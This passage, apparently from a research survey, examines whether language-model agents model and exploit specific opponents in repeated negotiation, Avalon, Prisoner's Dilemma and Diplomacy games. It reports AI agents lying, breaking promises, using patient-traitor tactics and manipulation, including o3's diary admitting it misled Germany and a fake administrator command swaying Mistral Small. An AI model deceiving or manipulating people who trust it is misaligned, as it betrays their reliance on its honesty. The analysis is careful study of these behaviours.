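In Liu and colleagues' method, the agent consults its experience before every move. The method adapts fictitious play to free text and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

1. The agent reviews the earlier negotiations and thinks of several strategies, usually five, with an offer and a message for each.
2. Another model, the imitator, reads the same record, summarises the opponent's pattern of behaviour and takes the opponent's part.
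3. For each candidate move, the agent's model and the imitator play out the rest of the negotiation until it ends in a deal or fails.
4. The agent plays the move that earned the most in simulation. After the real opponent replies, it repeats the procedure.

Suppose the agent is the seller and has closed three deals with a buyer at 52, 53 and 53. Each time, the buyer refused 56 but accepted once the price fell below 54. The agent now considers asking for 52, 56 or 60. The imitator accepts 52 at once, which would earn the agent 9. It refuses 56 but later agrees to 53, which would earn the agent 10.

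The record contains no demand as high as 60, so the imitator has no response to copy. It is instructed to assume the best outcome for the agent when it is unsure, so it accepts, and the simulated reward is 17. The agent then asks the real buyer for 60. If the buyer breaks off the talks, the agent earns nothing, but the imitator now has a refusal to copy, and the agent would ask for 56 in the next negotiation. This optimism leads the agent to test its opponent's limits, at the risk of losing some deals.

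The method depends on how well the imitator predicts the opponent. Liu and colleagues prove that, when rewards range from 0 to 1, the estimated reward of any plan is off by at most the sum of the imitator's errors over the opponent's remaining turns. The agent can lose up to twice that much by choosing the wrong plan. For example, a buyer might accept one offer 60 per cent of the time and another, equally profitable offer 40 per cent of the time, while the imitator estimates about 50 per cent for both. The agent may then choose the offer that is 20 percentage points less likely to be accepted, although each estimate was off by only about 10. The paper's own bound on this loss omits the factor of two.

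### How much the method gains

The researchers tested agents based on Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 against Gemini 2.5 Flash opponents, which also kept the full history. The agents chose among candidate moves using either a judge that read the history and picked one, or the full method. The table shows each approach's average gain over ten runs, compared with the same model using neither.

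| Agent | Who picks the move | Buyer | Seller | Exchange, moving first | Exchange, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Judge | +0.7 | +2.1 | +20.7 | +1.6 |
| Claude | Simulation | +3.0 | +2.8 | +30.7 | +1.9 |
| Qwen | Judge | +4.1 | +18.1 | −0.1 | +24.7 |
| Qwen | Simulation | +10.0 | +18.5 | +9.0 | +29.7 |
| Llama | Judge | −1.8 | +10.6 | −3.8 | +9.6 |
| Llama | Simulation | +4.8 | +14.7 | +13.3 | +6.1 |

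Simulation did better than the judge in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Some of the differences are small compared with the reported variation. For the Claude buyer, simulation gained 3.0 ± 1.5, compared with 2.0 ± 1.4 from letting the model think for longer. Liu and colleagues don't specify the unit of the gains or what the ± figures measure, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the size of any one gain.

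In another test, Gemini agents using the method faced opponents based on the other three models. Their gains were fairly similar, between 5.4 and 6.9 as buyers and between 4.1 and 5.2 as sellers. Agents using the method also did better than opponents that learned from experience in other ways, including with Fu and colleagues' critic.

Extra candidates increased the gain but required far more tokens. The next table shows the average gain for each number of candidates and, in brackets, the agent's token use as a multiple of its use without the method.

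| Agent | 2 candidates | 4 candidates | 6 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +4.3 (6×) | +12.1 (11×) | +12.9 (22×) | +12.7 (29×) |
| Claude | +3.1 (5×) | +4.7 (13×) | +3.7 (18×) | +6.5 (26×) |
| Qwen | +3.6 (5×) | +10.7 (9×) | +11.5 (11×) | +10.1 (23×) |
| Llama | +1.9 (4×) | +8.8 (6×) | +13.3 (10×) | +14.6 (13×) |

For Gemini and Qwen, four candidates produced nearly all of the gain. The simulations can run in parallel, so the agent doesn't have to take much longer to reply, but they still cost money.

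### A model of the opponent or a wider search?

Much of the gain comes from considering more moves, which would help against any opponent. With the judge alone, the Qwen seller gained almost as much as with the full method. Even an accurate imitator helps little if the candidate moves are all alike. When the researchers kept the imitator but drew the candidates independently, without first asking for different strategies, the Qwen buyer's gain fell from 10.0 to 1.6, and the Claude and Llama buyers did slightly worse than they did without any method.

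The record of past negotiations also seems to help. Liu and colleagues found that as the record grew, the imitator's top-ranked candidate more often matched the one ranked first in simulations with the real opponent. When both sides were Gemini 2.5 Flash, they used the smaller Flash-Lite as the imitator so that the agent would not be predicting a copy of itself. The method still worked when the opponent's private limit changed each game, so the agent can't simply have memorised a price.

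However, as with the poker notebooks, general lessons could explain the improvement, because the imitator can also learn from a longer record how language models usually haggle. Liu and colleagues report no test with another opponent's record or with no record, so it is unknown how much of the improvement comes from knowing this particular opponent. Most of it may come from a general improvement in search.

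### Agents with opponent profiles

Other developers have built memories of opponents into their agents. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulated trade talks between six countries. An agent based on GPT-4o mini ran three of the countries through 20 episodes of five simulated years each. Its opponent used the same model but carried nothing over between episodes. The agent kept records of past deals and their results, notes on strategy, and a profile of how trustworthy, predictable and ready to concede each counterpart was.

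The agent's score for the health of its economies rose from an average of 58.2 in the first three episodes to 73.2 in the last three. A version that lost its memory after every episode went from 58.4 to 65.2. That version couldn't learn between episodes, so its gain of nearly seven points must come from chance or from differences between the episodes. The full agent's gain was about eight points larger, which is better evidence of learning, but Kong and colleagues didn't test the profiles separately. The agent may mainly have learned which goods its partners could deliver, which would benefit both sides.

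*EvolveMAS* (2026) gives one illustrative example, in which a buyer's profile of a seller recorded that the seller responded well to concrete terms, and the buyer used this in later offers. In *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026), an ordinary program chooses the prices and a language model writes the messages. The program also tries different kinds of appeal, including several moral ones, and records which worked on a named opponent. Because the program does the learning, such an agent could exploit an opponent's susceptibility to particular arguments even if its language model never detected it.

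### Trust scores that agents fail to use

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, ran the kind of control that Liu and colleagues' study lacks. Five agents negotiated 20 five-issue projects in a row, and a proposal passed if four of the five accepted it. One agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail and disguised its obstruction as ordinary bargaining. No transcripts carried over between negotiations. Each honest agent kept only a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others, which it updated after every negotiation.

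The agents soon worked out whom to distrust. By the fifth game of the main experiment, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, 82.5 to 100 per cent of their assessments ranked the saboteur lowest, depending on the model and the scoring method. But giving agents the scores alone did not significantly increase the number of agreements for either model. The scores helped Grok when the prompt also explained how to use them in proposals and votes. The table shows Grok's results in groups with one tough honest bargainer and three more flexible ones, with ranges covering three ways of calculating the scores.

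| What the honest agents received | Negotiations that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| No scores | 45.5% |
| Scores without instructions | 35.5–45.0% |
| Every score fixed at 0.5, with instructions | 49.0% |
| Random scores, with instructions | 55.5% |
| The scores from the second row, with instructions | 61.5–66.0% |

The last row is the most informative. Sarker and colleagues took the scores that agents had formed without instructions and gave them to agents that had instructions. Agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, so the scores already contained enough information to improve agreement. The instructions alone can't explain the increase, because agreement was also 12.5 to 17 points higher with the real scores than with scores fixed at 0.5. In groups with two tough bargainers, the gains from adding instructions to the same scores were smaller and could be due to chance.

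This is a gap between belief and action across negotiations, though the agents were trying to work around an obstructive party rather than exploit a weak one. Better knowledge also didn't guarantee better results. Gemini formed the most accurate trust scores, but adding instructions made no significant difference to how often it reached agreement.

In their private reasoning, some honest agents correctly expected the saboteur to reject a proposal but wrongly concluded that it would fail whatever they did. They then voted against it. Four votes were enough to pass the proposal, so the saboteur could not have blocked it alone. It failed because an honest agent also voted against it.

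## Do language models remember how other players behaved in earlier games?

In the negotiations with a saboteur, an agent's memory of each other player was a single number. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), agents could remember much more. They repeatedly played The Resistance: Avalon, a party game of secret loyalties, with the same players. After each game they wrote notes about one another, which they received in the next. Avalon doesn't involve bargaining over prices, but players must agree on whom to trust with each task. The study mostly tests how agents observe, infer and remember. It is less informative about how they act on what they learn, and it doesn't measure what an agent gains by treating a particular opponent differently.

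### Hidden roles and written notes

In the five-player version, three players are good and two are evil. The evil players know each other. One good player, Merlin, also knows who is evil but must hide that knowledge. The group attempts up to five missions. For each one, a leader proposes a team of two or three, everyone comments, and a majority must approve the team. Its members then secretly play success or failure, and a single failure makes the mission fail. Good players always play success. Evil wins if three missions fail. If three succeed, an evil player called the Assassin gets one chance to name Merlin, and good wins only if the guess is wrong.

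OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played every seat in all 188 games:

| Games | Players | Notes from earlier games | Reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | Yes | Low |
| 60 | 5 to 10 | Yes | Low |
| 60 | 5 to 10 | No | Low |
| 18 | 5 | Yes | Low, medium or high |

At the end of each game, the program revealed all the roles. Each agent then wrote two or three sentences about its own play and a brief observation about every other player's style. In later games, the agent received its last three self-assessments and the observations it had accumulated. The agents chose for themselves what to record.

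In the game with the five tokens, B may go on believing promises from one game to the next, but Avalon players draw new roles every game, so a note that Bob was evil last time doesn't help predict whether he is evil now. It is more useful to remember a tell, a habit that differs between roles. Suppose Bob rejects the first proposed team 80 per cent of the time when evil and 40 per cent when good. A good player without special knowledge starts with a probability of one half that each of the other four is evil. If Bob rejects the first team, the probability that he is evil rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or two-thirds.

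But Bob, Alice, Charlie, Diana and Eve are all copies of GPT-5.1. Unless their notes have made them play differently, they all have the same tell, so remembering that Bob showed it doesn't help.

### What the agents wrote about each other

The agents did mention earlier behaviour in their discussions, and Ellawela counted 105 such references in the series of 50 games. In game 3, Bob preferred to start with Alice and Diana because both tended to play straightforwardly early on. In game 23, Eve preferred Alice and Bob because they had played more conservatively in earlier games.

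These references appeared in at most about one in seven messages. Each player sends one message per proposed team and a game has at least three missions, so the 50 games contain at least 750 messages. The true share may be smaller, because the count relied on phrases such as "usually", "tends to" and "previous", which a player could also use about an earlier mission in the same game. An agent may also cite a player's record to defend a choice it would have made anyway. If Bob was evil in game 3, for example, he might have praised Diana's record to get an accomplice onto the team.

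The agents described a player differently depending on its role. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which Bob was good and never after games in which Bob was evil. The counts were 28 and 1 for Alice and 16 and 1 for Eve. Each player is good in about 60 per cent of games, which explains only a small part of the difference.

However, the agents wrote these descriptions after learning everyone's role, as Ellawela acknowledges. An agent that has just found out that Bob was a traitor is unlikely to call him straightforward, even if his messages were exactly like everyone else's. An experimenter could test whether the agents had recognised a tell by asking for the descriptions before revealing the roles, then checking whether the wording predicts who the traitors are.

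Some differences between players seem too large to be accidents of wording. Over the 50 games, the agents called Charlie "subtle" 38 times and Alice nine times. Ellawela takes this as a stable reputation that sets Charlie apart, but the agents also called Diana "subtle" 35 times. Each player was the subject of about 200 observations. Copies of one model can acquire different reputations without starting with different dispositions. If Alice happens to be good in the first few games, the others will write that Alice is straightforward, and they may repeat that word from their notes when they next describe Alice. The difference could then become real through Alice's own notes, for example if Alice writes in a self-assessment that speaking plainly worked well.

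### Reputation and places on the team

Ellawela also examined whether a good reputation helped players get onto teams. By game 20, Alice had received 76 positive words, such as "reliable" and "safe", while Diana had received 63, Charlie 49, Bob 42 and Eve 29. In games 21 to 50, Alice and Diana together got 150 places on approved teams, 45.6 per cent more than the 103 that Bob and Eve got. The difference was still 38 per cent when Ellawela left out the times that leaders chose themselves.

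This is a correlation, and it comes from four players in one series of games. Even if reputation had no effect, the two players with the best reputations would get more places than the two with the worst about half the time, though not usually by such a wide margin. Alice and Diana may have been good more often in the later games, which would get them more places because Merlin tries to steer the group towards good players. The order of the names could also matter. Alice comes first both alphabetically and in reputation, and Eve comes last in both, so a leader that tended to pick from the top of a list would favour Alice regardless of what was in the notes. The three players in between don't follow this order, so it can't be the whole explanation.

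A version of the name swap would settle the question. Before game 21, an experimenter could swap the other players' notes about Alice with their notes about Eve. If Eve then got Alice's places, the notes would be the cause.

Even then, the leaders would only have learned whom to trust. To exploit someone's credulity, an agent has to know who trusts others too easily. Ellawela searched the notes for 15 words, including "trustworthy", "cautious" and "suspicious", but none described a player who is easily fooled. The prompt asked only for observations about playing style or patterns, but the agents may still have noted which players were easily fooled, and a search of the saved notes might find some examples.

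Ellawela uses "reputation exploitation" to mean relying on reputations to choose a team, which is also different from exploitation in the sense used here. Alice is the player who could exploit the group, by using its good reputation to get onto missions and ruin them when it is evil. Comparing Alice's win rate as an evil player with Eve's would show whether that reputation helped it win.

Some agents recognised that danger. In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if one of the trusted players was evil this time. Eve wanted to avoid reusing trusted pairs and suggested Bob and Charlie instead. Both had spotted a weakness in the group's reasoning, and Ellawela sees this as part of an arms race between strategies in which such caution became standard. However, Bob and Eve had the worst reputations, so they would have gained places if the others had stopped relying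 on the past. If the caution did become standard, Alice and Diana's advantage should have shrunk in the last 15 games, which anyone with the records could check.

### Did memory help anyone win?

The two sets of 60 games with five to ten players differ only in whether the agents received notes. Each cell in the table shows how often evil won in ten games.

| Players | With notes | Without notes |
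|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 60% |
| 6 | 50% | 60% |
| 7 | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | 100% | 90% |
| 9 | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 80% | 100% |

Altogether, evil won 40 games with notes and 48 without. The difference of 13 percentage points is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Games that share notes are also not fully independent, which makes the result less certain. If memory helped either side, it was the good side, which has to detect deception.

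Both sides had notes, so their advantages could have cancelled out, as in the repeated haggling between two Gemini agents. Like the poker notebooks, the notes also mixed observations about particular players with general lessons. A better experiment would give notes to only one player at a time and compare how well it does with its own earlier notes and with notes about a different group.

A memory of individual players should be most useful for the Assassin's guess. Merlin has to give hints without being recognised, and after every game the agents learn who Merlin was. If Diana always gives itself away as Merlin by objecting too early to a bad team, an evil player could note this and use it in a later game. Ellawela's figures for the 60 games with notes imply that the Assassins made 25 guesses and got five right. Picking a good player at random would have given about six correct guesses.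 There is no sign that the notes helped evil players identify Merlin, though a small benefit would be easy to miss with so few guesses.

### Longer reasoning and patient traitors

In the remaining 18 games, Ellawela varied how long GPT-5.1 reasoned before each decision, averaging 7.5 seconds at low effort, 37.5 at medium and 107 at high. An evil player on an early mission can let it succeed to gain the group's confidence, then ruin a later mission. Evil players did this in none of the six games at low effort, five of six at medium and four of six at high.

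The contrast with the low-effort games is probably exaggerated. Ellawela reports that evil players used the tactic in 27 of the 76 other five-player games (36 per cent), all played at low effort. At that rate, six games in a row without it would occur about 7 per cent of the time. (The 76 may include the six from the matched set, because those datasets contain only 70 five-player games. Without the six, the rate would be 39 per cent.) A rate of nine in 12 is still about twice as high. But these agents carried notes from game to game, so once one evil player had succeeded by waiting, the others could learn the tactic when the roles were revealed. The 12 games may therefore reflect fewer than 12 separate discoveries.

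A patient traitor builds trust with the whole group within a single game, and could do the same among strangers. The tactic would be evidence of learning about opponents only if an agent used it because it had recorded in its notes that these particular players read too much into early success. At least one agent wrote that it was wary of repeating the previous game's mistake of over-trusting early success, but it was guarding against its own credulity. Comparing how often agents used the tactic in games with and without notes, at the same level of effort, would show whether the notes encouraged it.

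Most work on hidden-role games can't address this question because the players start each game with no memory of earlier ones. In *AvalonBench*, an earlier benchmark that Ellawela builds on, models played single games against rule-based opponents. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) compares models from several companies in a small version of Mafia, another game with a secret traitor. Each player's initial memory contains only its role and what happened that night.

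### Records of a partner's choices

Simpler games show more clearly how much a record of past play helps a selfish player. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. In one arrangement, agents meet a new partner each round and see that partner's past interactions, including what those earlier partners had done before. An agent could therefore distinguish a partner who cooperates only with cooperators from one who cooperates even with known defectors. Defecting against the second kind of partner earns one point more than cooperating, but future partners will see the defection in the agent's record.

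All the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested always defected in one-off games with no added mechanism to encourage cooperation. Such a model would profit from a trusting partner without knowing anything about that partner. Repeating the game led to cooperation, but cooperation declined drastically when the co-players varied.

Memory can also change how a model treats everyone. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), two or three copies of the same model play repeated dilemmas and can see between 0 and 80 of the previous rounds. The agents are told that another round is very likely, typically 99 per cent, so they have a lasting reason to cooperate. The paper links longer recall to a loss of cooperative intent. If that is right, an agent with notes might cheat a trusting opponent more often simply because it has become less cooperative in general. The sceptical script in the test described earlier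 would reveal such a change.

### A record of who tells the truth

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) gave agents a record of their neighbours' honesty. Twenty agents, all based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, built up industry and military forces for up to 40 turns. Each agent had about five neighbours on average, and could attack them and seize their industry. Production and armies used up a shared biosphere, and if it ran out, everyone lost. The researchers falsely told the agents that clean industry could restore the biosphere.

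Each turn, an agent could tell its neighbours whom it would attack next, or that it would attack nobody. An announcement counted as false if the agent then did something else. Agents made false announcements 44 per cent of the time without permission to lie and 65 per cent of the time with it. In most of these cases, the agent threatened an attack and then attacked nobody or someone other than the announced target. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only 0.4 to 2 per cent of cases. Some false announcements may have been changes of plan rather than lies, since an agent that sincerely announces an attack may find a turn later that its target has grown too strong.

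In half of these conditions, each agent saw how often each neighbour's past announcements had been true. The next table shows the average outcomes with and without this information.

| | Biosphere left, no record | Biosphere left, with record | Agents surviving, no record | Agents surviving, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission to lie | 40% | 54% | 26% | 32% |
| Permission to lie | 46% | 61% | 40% | 47% |

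The record barely changed how often agents lied overall, but it made attacks after a promise of peace even rarer. Agents may have avoided the most damaging kind of lie because their neighbours would see it, or neighbours may have been better prepared for agents who had lied before. Either way, the record seems to have helped agents protect themselves more than it helped them exploit others.

The experiment also gave agents little opportunity to exploit credulity. The program calculated each neighbour's truthfulness for them, using only earlier turns of the same game. This record didn't show who believed lies, which an exploiter would want to know. Each agent made its announcements to all its neighbours, so it couldn't send a false promise only to the most trusting one. It could still have chosen that neighbour as its victim, but Bhandary and colleagues did not test whether agents did so.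 Repeated promise games in which agents keep trust scores come closer to such a test.

### How people respond to a negotiator's reputation

Experiments on people have separated a negotiator's reputation from the behaviour behind it. In *Tough guys finish last*, Tinsley, O'Connor and Sullivan (2002) randomly paired relative novices with more experienced negotiators and had them bargain by email. They told half the novices that their counterparts were experts at claiming value for themselves. This label was fictitious, so any difference between the two groups came from the label rather than the counterparts' past behaviour. Ellawela's comparison of Alice and Eve does not separate reputation from behaviour in this way.

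Novices who had been warned judged their counterparts' intentions more negatively. They also used more tactics for claiming value and fewer for finding joint gains. Together, the two sides gained less than pairs in the control group. The experts normally got more for themselves, but not when they had the tough reputation. Here, invented information about an opponent led people to defend themselves against a supposed strength.

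People don't necessarily take advantage of a counterpart who seems cooperative. According to *Let Your Reputation Precede You*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, studies by Tinsley and O'Connor found that negotiators randomly assigned a reputation for collaboration got better deals than those with a tough or unknown reputation. In a study described by the Kellogg School of Management, negotiators earned reputations over a semester as liars, tough but fair, or "cream puffs", and people were much more likely to use aggressive tactics against the liars. This resembles retaliation or self-defence more than exploitation, which would mean being toughest on the cream puffs.

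Reputation also affects how much people lie. SimanTov-Nachlieli, Har-Vardi and Moran (2020), in *When negotiators with honest reputations are less (and more) likely to be deceived*, found that people deceived a counterpart less when the counterpart had a reputation for honesty, partly because they expected to feel bad after lying and wanted to be honest in return. When the reputation proved false, this protection disappeared and could even become a disadvantage. These results show that knowing something good about an opponent can make a person less willing to cheat, and a language model trained on human writing might respond in the same way. They don't show how people would respond to a note saying that an opponent believes anything, because an honest negotiator isn't necessarily credulous.

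Reputations that people earn can also be poor guides to behaviour. *The Origins of Reputation* (Anderson and Shirako, 2007) followed 80 business students through four negotiations, each with a randomly assigned partner. After each one, students rated how cooperatively their partner had behaved. A student's average rating from partners correlated only 0.29 with their reputation at the end of the course, accounting for about 8 per cent of the differences in reputation. Ratings of the same student were also barely consistent from week to week, perhaps because behaviour varied with the task and the partner, or because partners judged the same behaviour differently. A student's conduct in one negotiation would therefore have been little help to anyone trying to exploit them in the next.

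The link between behaviour and reputation was strong only for students who were already well known in the class. Something similar may happen in Avalon, where the other players see more of how Alice plays because Alice goes on more missions, and learn less about Eve, whom they leave out.

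## Do language models single out trusting players in Diplomacy and So Long Sucker?

Players in the board games Diplomacy and So Long Sucker have more to promise each other than Avalon players do, because they usually need help from rivals to win. Nothing obliges anyone to return a favour, and language models break many promises in both games. That alone doesn't show that they single out trusting players, because a victim may have been an easy target for other reasons, such as badly placed armies in Diplomacy.

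### Why Diplomacy players make promises

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player wins by holding 18. Each turn, the players negotiate, mostly in private, then secretly write orders for their armies and fleets and reveal them all at once.

In Diplomacy, every unit has the same strength, and there is no luck. A single French army can't drive a German army out of Munich, because one unit against one is a draw. If an Italian army supports the attack, France wins by two to one. France therefore has a reason to ask Italy for support and promise something in return. Italy will find out whether France keeps its word only when the players reveal their orders. France can also promise Germany peace. If Germany believes this and sends its army elsewhere, France can move into Munich unopposed.

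### What the agents record about each other

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built a program that lets language models play whole games of Diplomacy without special training. After negotiating, each agent writes itself a summary of what it has agreed to, whether it intends to keep those agreements, and its current goals. The summary also labels every other power as an enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or an ally. Each agent also has a private diary and a list of the orders that all the powers gave in earlier turns.

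An agent could use these records to learn that another player is too trusting. If Germany has twice moved its army away after France promised peace, even though it lost a supply centre the first time, France could write in its diary that Germany still believes its promises. France couldn't record this with the five labels alone, since an "ally" may be a loyal partner or an easy victim.

In Diplomacy, France will learn how trusting Germany is mainly from its own dealings with Germany, because other players' messages to Germany are private. France sees a German army leave the Italian border, but not the Italian message that persuaded Germany to move it. In the game with the five tokens, by contrast, A could read C's false promise to B.

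### How often models broke their promises

Duffy and colleagues measured reliability by following four models, each of which played France in eight games. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o identified France's promises and sorted them into four types. A second copy compared each promise with France's next orders and counted it as broken if France acted against it or failed to do what it had promised. The table shows the share of promises that each model broke.

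| Model | Not to attack, or to protect | To stay neutral | To attack together | To support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |

Each of the four models broke between 60 and 78 per cent of its promises to support another power or join it in an attack. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models take into account how much a promise would limit their strategy, and break the most restrictive ones.

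Incompetence could produce the same pattern. A player that never moved would keep every promise of neutrality but break every promise to attack, and keeping a promise of support requires an order that names the right unit and the right move. The game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the tested models' orders as invalid. With the original prompts, Mistral Small ordered its units to stay where they were 59 per cent of the time. It also broke more of its promises to attack or support than any other model.

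The judging adds some uncertainty. Three copies of GPT-4o with different randomness settings agreed 84 per cent of the time when judging the same 50 messages. The researchers' chance-corrected score of 0.5 implies that about 68 per cent agreement would be expected by chance. The check measures only how far GPT-4o agrees with itself, not whether its judgements are right.

The agents' summaries could help to distinguish lies from mistakes. Suppose France promised to support Italy but didn't. The promise was probably a lie if France wrote in its summary that it had no intention of helping, but France made a mistake if it wrote that it would help and then gave an invalid order. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) released data from their games alongside the published version of *Democratizing Diplomacy*, so other researchers could look for such cases.

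### Trusting victims or nearby ones?

The models broke promises to their immediate neighbours more often than promises to other powers, as one would expect from the map. Early in the game, France can attack Germany but can't reach Turkey, so it will keep a promise to leave Turkey alone whether it means to or not. The standard prompt also included an instruction to expand aggressively, which gave every agent a reason to attack whoever was closest.

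The benchmark games could hardly have shown a preference for exploiting trusting players. Six copies of the same small model, Devstral Small, played all the tested model's opponents, so although their circumstances differed, none was a more trusting player than the others. The tested model also always played France, so it had the same neighbours in every game.

As models gained supply centres in these games, they increasingly rated all the other players as enemies, while the others stayed more neutral towards them. A growing power's neighbours therefore don't expect an attack. But this gap in ratings opened with every other player, so it isn't evidence that the power had identified a particularly trusting one.

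Duffy and colleagues have a tool that would make a better test practical. It replays a single turn 30 to 120 times, using about an eightieth of the text that the same number of full games would need. An experimenter could choose a turn in which Germany and Italy are equally exposed to a French attack, then edit the history so that Germany had fallen for a false French promise earlier in the game in half of the replays, and Italy had in the other half. If France tended to deceive whichever country had fallen for the promise, that country's credulity would be the cause.

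Another option is to seat two different models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o, next to France and swap them between games. In the study, Llama rated other players more warmly than they rated it in about 40 per cent of its relationships, while GPT-4o rated others less warmly than they rated it in more than 40 per cent. The experimenter would first have to check that Llama was easier to fool, because a model that rates other players warmly may not act on their false promises.

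### A compliant Italy and a compliant Turkey

Two games that Duffy and colleagues describe in detail look more like exploitation. In one, Kimi K2 played France and Devstral Small played Italy. France told Italy to withdraw two armies or face an all-out attack. If Italy obeyed, France would move an army into Tuscany, next to Rome, and discuss a demilitarised zone. Italy did everything France asked, but France invaded it a year and a half later in game time.

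Kimi wrote in its private diary that the army in Tuscany threatened Italy, and that moving it to Rome would disrupt the Italian south. In this extract, Kimi gives a military reason for the invasion and doesn't mention Italy's obedience. Kimi may have concluded that Italy would give in to anything, but it would have had the same military reason to attack a stubborn Italy whose armies were in the same places.

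In the other game, Kimi played Turkey and was the victim of OpenAI's o3, which played Russia. Russia demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, and Turkey agreed, although it could have defended itself. Russia then moved on Ankara too, and eliminated Turkey two years after the first demand. Near the end, Russia offered Turkey an honourable exit and peace in any future games if it disbanded its last fleet. The offer was worthless unless the players would remember it in their next game, but Turkey accepted it and volunteered information about Italy.

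Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi dominates weaker models and submits to stronger ones, though they say it is unclear how. This would require Kimi to assess its opponents to some extent. We can't tell from the two games whether it does, because the stronger model was also in a strong position on the board when it made its demands. Kimi might instead bully any player when it has more armies nearby and give way to any player that threatens it. Swapping the models while keeping the positions the same would show which explanation is right.

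Turkey's surrender is also closer to conceding early than to trusting too easily. A player that expects to lose even more by fighting can give up a city without believing any of the other side's promises.

### Diaries that admit to lying

Duffy had earlier run similar games for the media company Every. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) reported that the best models "learned to lie, deceive, and betray". They may have lied when the game rewarded it, without becoming more deceptive from one game to the next. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* describes some of the models as master manipulators and others as pacifists.

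Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* reports that o3 was the clear winner over 15 games and wrote in its private diary that it had deliberately misled Germany. The entry suggests that the deception was intentional, which a broken promise alone can't show. But it is only one entry, and it doesn't show whether o3 chose Germany because it was the most trusting player or for another reason, such as Germany being in its way.

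Firstpost also reports that Claude preferred peace to victory. A player that keeps cooperating while others cheat has a weakness that opponents can exploit. To test whether the other models responded to this weakness, a researcher could compare how often they betrayed Claude with how often they betrayed a warier model playing the same country.

### Does trust pay?

Duffy and colleagues tested how easily Mistral Small changes its opinion of an enemy. They had it play all six of the other powers in a position where each regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey then had one round of negotiation to improve its relations, using a method the researchers had chosen. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Lies succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and a fake administrator's command that the recipient was supposed to obey succeeded 31 per cent of the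 time.

An attempt counted as a success if the label improved at all, even from "enemy" to "unfriendly", so it could succeed without the recipient changing any orders. The researchers also supplied the tactics. Mistral Small evidently has a weakness that other models can exploit, but the experiment doesn't test whether they would discover it by watching Mistral Small play.

One of the strongest models may have failed to use the trust it had. When o3 played France, the other powers still regarded it favourably as its army grew. In games without messages, o3 scored 3.1 points more as France than Kimi did, but in games with messages its lead was only 0.65 points. Duffy and colleagues had suspected that good relationships made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. The smaller lead fits that idea, but the lead in games with messages is so uncertain that the two leads differ by only about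 0.9 standard errors.

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in about 4,000 games between people. Players who used any of these tactics more often tended to gain more supply centres in the same year. The correlation was 0.24 for discussing concrete moves, 0.20 for building rapport and 0.15 for reassuring the other player. These correlations are modest, and success may cause some of the talk, since a player with more units has more moves to discuss.

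Li and colleagues then had three small models each write a single reply in 1,000 of the human negotiations. All three offered less reassurance and shared fewer personal thoughts than people did. Reassurance helps a deceiver because it can stop a victim from calling its armies home. But a single reply can't show whether a model would reassure Germany more after seeing that reassurance worked on Germany. An exploiter would also have to choose whom to reassure, which the study doesn't measure.

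### What a targeted player could do

A player that knows it might be a target can check whether an offer is too good to be true. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a program that does this for proposals in Diplomacy. It calculates three quantities, which are easy to see in the five-token game, where A promises B eight tokens in return for five.

- The bait is what B would gain by accepting if A kept its promise: 8 − 5 = 3.
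- The switch is what B would lose if it accepted and A broke the promise instead of keeping it: 8 − 0 = 8.
- The edge is what A, if it intends to cheat, gains from B's acceptance: 12 − 0 = 12.

Diplomacy has no table listing these payoffs, so the researchers took them from Cicero, a Meta program that plays at a human level and can estimate how good any combination of orders is for each player. They then trained a classifier to combine the three quantities with the wording of the message.

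The researchers tested the classifier on 1,000 messages between people, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. It flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. It missed the other 61 lies, 41 of which contained no explicit proposal that it could evaluate. In a second collection of games, human reviewers checked the messages it flagged and judged about 73 per cent of them to be correctly flagged.

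Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, did much worse on its own, even with Cicero's prediction of the sender's moves. It flagged 45.5 per cent of the messages as lies and caught 55 per cent of the actual lies. Flagging the same number of messages at random would have caught about 45.5 per cent. A player that followed Llama's warnings would have refused nearly half of all proposals, most of them honest, and probably lost its allies.

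In the classifier's only false alarm, Germany proposed a plan to Russia that it could have profited from betraying, but Germany kept its word. The bait, switch and edge don't depend on intent, so in the five-token game they would still be 3, 8 and 12 if A fully intended to pay. They measure how much B risks and how tempted A will be, but B would still need A's record to judge whether A will give in. A deceiver could use the same quantities to design an attractive offer, but it would need B's record to know whether B would accept it.

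### So Long Sucker

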